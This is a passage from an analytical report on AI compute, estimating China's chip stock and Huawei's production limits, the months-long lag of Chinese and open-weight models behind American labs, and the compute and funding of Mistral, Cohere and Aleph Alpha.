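Chinese officials publish a total of their own. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 exaFLOP/s in June 2025 at 16-bit precision. One exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second, so at the H100's 16-bit speed the total comes to:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 797,000 H100s

This is well under half of the 2 million H100e that outsiders estimate for the end of the year. Part of the difference arises because the figure is from an earlier date and Chinese companies were adding chips quickly. Much of the rest is probably chips that the count missed. Owners of smuggled chips have little reason to declare them, and a count of domestic data centres would leave out chips rented abroad.

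The official figure of 788 exaFLOP/s is for 16-bit precision, so dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly halve the result to 400,000 H100 equivalents. Officials don't always use 16 bits, either. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaFLOP/s for 2025 at 32-bit precision, which can't be compared with the 788.

A later official speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, gives 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2025. If that was measured at 16-bit precision, it would equal 1.6 million H100s, much closer to the outside estimates. But it would mean that China had added 800,000 H100e in six months, when Huawei's output for the whole year was about 550,000. Officials may have counted more sites or mixed precisions in the later figure.

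ChinaTalk also tried to work out China's compute from the demand for it. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that serving all of China's AI users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity, that takes 431,000 H100e of installed chips. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20 per cent of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, and divides:

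558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The result matches ChinaTalk's count of chips almost exactly, but the match means little. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, so dividing it by 0.2 counts idleness twice. Dividing only the working chips, about 270,000 H100e on average, by 0.2 would give roughly 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's own method gives 1.9 million if 30 per cent of the chips are working and 5.6 million if 10 per cent are. The demand estimate supports a figure in the low millions but is too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 million from 3 million.

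### Huawei's limits in memory and manufacturing

Whether China catches up depends mostly on Huawei, which has replaced Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's will provide 880,000 H100e of compute against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4 per cent as much. At the extremes of the estimates, the figure is at most 6 per cent. McGuire had also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

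Memory is the tightest limit. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions, the 950DT with HBM and the 950PR with slower memory. Epoch AI expects this mix:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

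Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure. They also concluded that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM. That conclusion now looks wrong, because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without foreign HBM. The 950PR is suited to the first stage of serving, when the model processes the user's prompt, but its slow memory makes it much less suited to writing the answer.

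The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. This forecast excludes smuggled HBM and any successor to the 950PR, so it is closer to a lower bound than a central estimate. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide, which is implausible, its output would be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

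Manufacturing is the other limit. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Less than half of the chips SMIC makes at this level work, against about 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, while TSMC needs three for a similar process, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

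As Chinese factories make more HBM, slow chips will become the bigger problem. The 950DT has only half the 8-bit speed of the four-year-old H100.

### Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates these limits. It is among China's largest AI data centres and had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put that at roughly 7 per cent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

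Epoch AI used satellite images to identify which buildings were running, for example by looking for moving fans on the cooling towers. It estimated their capacity from the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. The site had 19,000 H100e by June 2025, 41,000 by May 2026 and 81,000 by August 2026. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, though one report describes a possible second phase that would bring the campus to 50 buildings.

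Horinger's computing equipment has 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100e. CoreWeave's 2024 expansion, which was mostly H100s, took 1,472 watts per chip. Huawei hardware therefore needs about 40 per cent more electricity than Nvidia hardware from two years earlier for the same rated compute.

### The case that China will catch up

This inefficiency may not matter much because China has ample electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's rapid expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. Even at Horinger's rate, all the AI compute in China would need only about 4 gigawatts. China can supply enough power to run inefficient chips, and it would gain ground if the American power shortages that Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear occurred. However, the electricity helps only if China has the chips to use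 it.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that China could use four or ten times as many weaker chips because AI is "a parallel computing problem", in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The essay *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* likewise argues that Huawei's systems matter more than its individual chips.

Nvidia links 72 chips in its fastest network, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 and Huawei's next system will link 8,192. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes another Huawei system with 15,488. Huawei's systems should work best for models that have many specialised parts and use only a few at a time, because Huawei can spread the parts over thousands of chips.

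But distant chips in the 8,192-chip system share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the system handles congestion. Chinese chips also have a mixed record in training. Huawei engineers could not complete a training run of DeepSeek's R2 model on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese hardware can now handle large training runs.

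Better links between chips would not make up for how few Huawei makes. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 46 million of Huawei's 950DTs, thirty times as many AI chips as the company is likely to make.

State support could raise that number. A government fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, China's main memory maker, and Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own factories, according to Patel and colleagues. Together these factories could eventually make more advanced chips than SMIC does. Tao reports that data centres with government support must use Chinese chips, which guarantees Huawei customers whose complaints can help it improve its software. CXMT's capacity for HBM could grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is up to 20 times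 its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

The government's own target is more modest, at 9,800 exaFLOP/s by 2030 with $532 billion of investment over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If the target is measured at 16-bit precision, it equals about 10 million H100s, half of what the world had at the end of 2025. To reach it, China's compute would need to grow by only 44 per cent a year from the official 2025 figure, while the world's stock has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

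A breakthrough in lithography would change the outlook most. With its own EUV machines, China could make denser chips and get more working chips from each wafer. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have them before the 2030s.

Huawei plans to use a substitute called LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits. China can still import most of the machines needed to bond the layers. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, made in 2026, fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. If 70 per cent of phone dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will. With the same number of defects per unit of area, about 1 per cent of stacks made from the largest dies would work. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser chips.

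Huawei could also move faster than planned. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company presented an accelerated roadmap in September 2026, but they still consider it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first real test of Epoch AI's forecast, because the stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by then. If Huawei ships well over a million chips with Chinese HBM that year, the memory shortage is ending sooner than Epoch AI expects. If output falls, or Huawei again relies on slower memory for half its chips, the forecast is about right. According to Shilov, Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, so large foreign sales would also suggest that the shortage was over.

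Satellite images could reveal whether China starts building larger AI sites. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of the 950DT chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100e, or roughly as much compute as the Horinger site. A Chinese site with 500,000 H100e before 2028 would be strong evidence against the current projections.

The best evidence on rented chips will come from licence applications under the remote-access rule. They should give the US government its first direct count of this compute, though it may not publish the count.

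A mass-produced Ascend chip with circuits clearly denser than SMIC can print today would be evidence that China had solved the lithography problem, but a prototype EUV machine in a Chinese laboratory would not be enough. Teardowns of chips on sale would reveal the denser circuits within months.

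## How far a lab falls behind when it has less compute

On public tests, the best models from Chinese labs with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have trailed the best American models by two to four months. The gap is probably larger on tests that labs cannot prepare for. Smaller differences in compute predict very little about which lab will have the better model. For example, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but it had the strongest public model a year later.

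### Compute per lab

Estimates for individual labs count the chips each lab uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but new chips take time to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The three labs had 20 to 30 per cent of the running compute. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the five biggest developers probably had less than half. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller labs, image generators and many other uses.

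In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five, in H100e:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 per cent range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
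| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of Google's working chips.

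Dean (2025) came close to predicting these numbers in the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In April 2025 Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of the year, with the leading lab using about 9 per cent, or 1.6 million. The actual world total was 20 to 23 million. Dean's estimates for the end of 2024, 460,000 for OpenAI and 360,000 for Anthropic, look too high, so the labs grew faster in 2025 than Dean predicted.

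Dean was much further off on training runs, expecting the leading lab to use about 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a single model by February 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, a fortieth of that. The comparison is only suggestive because Dean had OpenAI in mind, but it fits the finding that final training runs use a minority of a lab's research compute.

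No comparable table exists for Chinese labs, but Dean estimated that together they used about 3 per cent of the world's compute to develop frontier models at the end of 2024. That was roughly 240,000 H100e, about as much as Meta's lab alone had.

### The lag in months

The newest measurement of the lag is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

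| Model | Lab | Year | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 days |

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so the lag for paying users was only 52 days. A lag grows every day until the next release, and Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December 2026.

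The gap in points swings even more. On Artificial Analysis' other main scale, the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 came within 3 points of the best closed model in July 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 12 points before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it back to 3 in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was 11 to 12 points again by 4 December. How far behind China appears therefore depends on whether the latest release was Chinese or American.

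Averages are more reliable. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI average was three months. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

There are two reasons to think the true lag is longer. First, labs can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Labs can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

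The other reason is that American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports scores that Kaplan published for Anthropic's unreleased models, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. A model from September 2026 scored 181.8 and one from November scored 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the public record in November, scored 179.4, so Anthropic was about two months ahead of its own best product. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

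A rough calculation shows how large a lag a lab with a tenth of the compute should have. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Suppose the smaller lab uses the same algorithms as the leader. Its lag is then the time the leader needs to become ten times better off:

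lag in years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly growth in effective compute)

If only algorithms improve, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the lag is about 15 months. If both labs' training runs also grow at the long-term rate of 4.2-fold a year, effective compute grows 25-fold a year and the lag is about 9 months. The lag on private benchmarks matches the 9-month figure. The lag on public indices is far shorter, at two to four months, probably partly because smaller labs have made up for some of their missing compute and partly because those indices overstate their performance.

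### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta

DeepSeek gave the first strong evidence that a lab could do well with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that its R1 model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 imitated, is 4 × 10²⁵, though that figure is speculative. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind the leaders and V4 Pro, from April 2026, 2.2 months behind. But V4 Pro scored 52 on the Intelligence Index when the leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). A model can be two months behind and still score far lower if the leaders have just made a large jump.

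Moonshot has come closest to the frontier. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a lab short of compute can still build a large model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October 2026, it scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before, and that K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

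Alibaba is much larger than Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and it has its own chip unit, access to rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and a US licence to buy H200s. Yet Artificial Analysis ranks models from those three labs and Tencent at the top of its open-weight list, with none from Alibaba. This is only weak evidence that compute doesn't predict how Chinese labs rank, because Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases and its best model may not be eligible for the list.

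Meta is the clearest case of a lab that has ample compute but does not lead. In 2024 it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as many operations as GPT-4's training took, and came within 71 days of the frontier. It then built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Meta trained its next large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 of these chips but never released it. In 2025 the company spent $15 billion to bring in the head of the data firm Scale AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised researchers more compute per person than any competitor. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

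SpaceXAI has had similar trouble. Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Since May 2026 the company has rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $15 billion a year. A lab that uses its chips less well can evidently rent them to one that would use them better, as long as the other lab can pay.

### Ways to make up for missing compute

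Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether labs with a tenth of the compute of larger labs can close the gap by inventing better algorithms, copying other labs' research or training on other labs' models. Each method narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both adopt the same improvement, the gap remains tenfold.

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes one example, Moonshot's attention residuals. Each layer of a standard model receives the sum of the earlier layers' results. Moonshot's version lets a layer give more weight to the earlier blocks that are most useful to it. A test model with this change matched a standard one while using 20 per cent less training compute. Offsetting a tenfold compute gap would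 take about ten independent improvements of this size, and competitors would have to adopt none of them, but they can adopt Moonshot's because it publishes its methods.

Larger labs can also find new algorithms more easily because they can test more ideas at full scale. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in bigger runs. Larger labs also pay better: a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

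Copying is faster than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Often the most valuable information is that something works. But the copier still has to work out the details and run its own training, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Even with copying, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

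Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, favours the smaller lab most clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using it to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how much of R1's ability each one acquired on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

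| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half on the science test and the harder mathematics. The 7B model lost about 30 per cent on those two. Distillation therefore saves an enormous amount of compute on some skills and much less on others. Epoch AI guesses that, over a broad range of tests, it makes a lab's compute go several times further, though not ten times. Distillation also takes little data. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But distilled models tend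 to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and labs still need their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. An American lab can also stop distillation of its best model by not releasing it.

### The accusation of September 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one US official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese labs told Reuters it was one factor among several.

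American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in the same period, which created a rough natural experiment in how much Chinese labs depended on it. Chinese labs released no flagship model between late July and late October, and some observers took this as proof that they could not advance without the outputs of American models. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot attributes the earlier jump to Kimi K3 to its own changes in architecture.

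The timing partly supports 佘. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, leaving little time to collect its answers and train on them. But Moonshot could have used answers that it or others had collected from earlier models before the defences tightened. One release is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If Chinese labs stay three or four months behind through 2027 while the defences remain effective, distillation was probably not the main cause of their success.

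### Why the gap could widen

The leading labs' biggest advantage is in experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its compute, or around 900,000 H100e, to research and development in 2025. That is nearly half as much as all the compute located in China.

Leading labs also increasingly use their own models for research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance. A lab with few chips and a weaker model gets less of this help. It may also learn less from the leaders than before, since Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the published version on the grounds that it could speed up other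 developers.

Serving users takes chips away from research in the short run but brings in revenue that pays for more chips later. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on compute to about $6 billion. Labs that publish their weights save chips by letting other companies serve their models, but those companies then collect much of the revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs can use feedback from their users for reinforcement learning, and argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

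Epoch AI uses an extrapolation to illustrate how fast compute could concentrate. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their stock each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. They would probably hit limits on money or chip supply first, but even part of this growth would leave other labs much further behind.

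So far the gap has been fairly stable. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the difference in total compute between American and Chinese labs had not changed much, and that this was why the lag had not either. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. The lag has averaged four months since January, slightly longer than the earlier figure of three months, but the difference is too small to show a trend.

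### What 10²⁶ operations can and cannot buy

Kaplan's disclosure surprised many outsiders, who had assumed that the best models took far more compute. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold at which their AI safety laws cover a model. Kaplan attributes the low figure to fast progress in algorithms and thinks a lab might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in one run. Anthropic had expected otherwise in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

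In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning.

An owner of 24,000 H100-class chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that:

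24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (9.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10.4 million seconds ≈ 120 days

Renting the cluster for that long would cost about $90 million to $140 million, at $1.30 to $2 per chip-hour. Meta announced two clusters of this size in 2024, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has about the same number of chips. One such cluster has roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many countries could therefore afford a training run as large as those used to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

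The resulting model would still not match a Claude model, because Anthropic uses methods it developed through years of experiments, most of them unpublished. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lab whose methods are a third as efficient would need almost a year on the same cluster to train an equally good model.

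The smaller lab would also have no chips left for experiments during those 120 days. OpenAI could use its research compute to finish the same run in about three days, or to do 37 such runs side by side over the four months and keep the best. If the smaller lab made a serious mistake in its only run, it would lose four months, as long as the average lag of open-weight models. Even if the run succeeded, the model's design would be four months old, and the lab would then need the same chips to serve it.

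Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all. The largest, Fable and Mythos, could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting it, as the commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out in the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If so, the 24,000 chips would be enough for a run on the scale of Anthropic's mid-sized models but not its best. The same cluster could complete a run as large as DeepSeek-R1's in five days. For the owner of such a cluster, getting enough chips for the final run is less of an obstacle than gaining the experience and running the experiments needed to use them well.

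## The AI labs of France, Germany and Canada

Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg are the best-known third-tier labs in Europe and Canada, but none has a model near the frontier. Mistral and Cohere still raised billions in 2026 and are growing quickly, while Aleph Alpha gave up on large general models and agreed to join Cohere. Fortune (2026) lists Cohere and Mistral among the few prominent companies building large models outside the United States and China.

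| | Mistral | Cohere | Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Valuation | Over €21 billion (September 2026) | C$35.7 billion (October 2026) | About $2 billion, implied by the Cohere deal |
| Large model of known size | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion parameters | Command A, 111 billion | Luminous Supreme, 70 billion |
| Yearly revenue | Above $400 million (rate in February 2026) | $240 million (2025) | Under €1 million (2023) |
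| Compute | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, 44 megawatts | Mostly rented; C$1.7 billion of new capacity in Canada by 2030 | Schwarz Group's cloud, after the merger |
| Customers | ASML, HSBC, the French armed forces | RBC, Fujitsu, Bell Canada | Public authorities, including the state of Baden-Württemberg |

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. The company became known for open-weight models, which customers can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, sometimes without an internet connection. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Mistral presents itself as a non-American alternative and stresses European control over infrastructure.

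Mistral announced in December 2025 that it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a three-month run on those chips would come to:

3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and a tenth of 10²⁶, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The three-month run length is an assumption, but doubling it would not change the comparison much.

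DeepSeek's V3 is very similar to Mistral Large 3. V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, and Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion, with 41 billion active. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and released it a year before Mistral's model. So a shortage of chips for the final run can't explain why Mistral was later. DeepSeek may have had more compute for experiments, or its researchers may have found a good design sooner.

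Mistral Large 3 started in sixth place among open-weight models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' blind comparisons of two answers. Chinese labs have since released much stronger models and hold the top places on Artificial Analysis' open-weight list. The best Chinese models trail the American leaders by two to four months on public tests, so Mistral's lag must be longer.

Mistral's business has grown faster than its standing in the rankings. Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. ASML is both a customer and an investor.

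### Mistral's data centres and its investors

Until 2025 Mistral rented its compute. In June of that year it announced Mistral Compute, a cloud service built with Nvidia that would rent chips as well as models to European customers. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to equip a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It has also announced a site in Sweden and a target of 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027.

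Owning data centres helps Mistral sell to customers that worry about American cloud companies. A ministry with that concern gains little from a French model if it has to run it on an American company's servers. Mistral also keeps the margin that a cloud company would charge, but it takes on debt and the risk that its chips will be out of date before it recovers their cost.

The Paris site has around 34,500 H100e, at about 2.5 H100e per chip, which is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months. But OpenAI had 50 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and Mistral also has to use the same chips to serve its customers. If the 200 megawatts of capacity is as efficient as the Paris site, it will provide about 157,000 H100e, or between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2027.

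All the chips at the Paris site come from Nvidia, so US export rules apply to them wherever they are. The United States has not restricted sales to France, but Mistral would have no equivalent supplier if it did. If a customer switches from an American model to Mistral's, Mistral becomes the company that can cut off the service, but the service still runs on American hardware.

Mistral's capital is more varied. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the September 2026 round. The American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The European Commission set up the fund, worth roughly €5 billion, so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. ASML had led the previous round, of €1.7 billion, a year earlier. Stanciuc considers it significant that manufacturers led both rounds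 rather than American venture capital firms, though such firms had led earlier rounds, including Andreessen Horowitz in 2023.

ASML and Samsung own stakes in Mistral, which tie it to two of the chokepoints that middle powers hold, lithography and high-bandwidth memory. These stakes do not guarantee Mistral a supply of chips, because neither company decides whom Nvidia supplies.

Mistral says the €3 billion is a record for a European technology company. It is about $3.4 billion, or less than eight weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, which was reportedly $6 billion a quarter.

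### Aleph Alpha, from a German general model to a merger

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach in 2019. The company trained a family of language models called Luminous, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Many in Germany saw Aleph Alpha as the country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 the company announced more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and Schwarz Group, the owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland.

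Much less of that was ordinary investment than the headline suggested, because a large part was promised orders and research funding from the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, the owner of Schwarz Group. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Aleph Alpha's total venture funding at about $126 million. The company's 2023 revenue was under €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), so it had almost no income to spend on larger models.

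In 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted its business to PhariaAI, software that lets ministries and manufacturers run AI models, including other companies' models, under their own control. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September of that year that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company kept training small specialised models and helped customers use them. The Decoder reports that Aleph Alpha ousted its founder shortly before the deal with Cohere.

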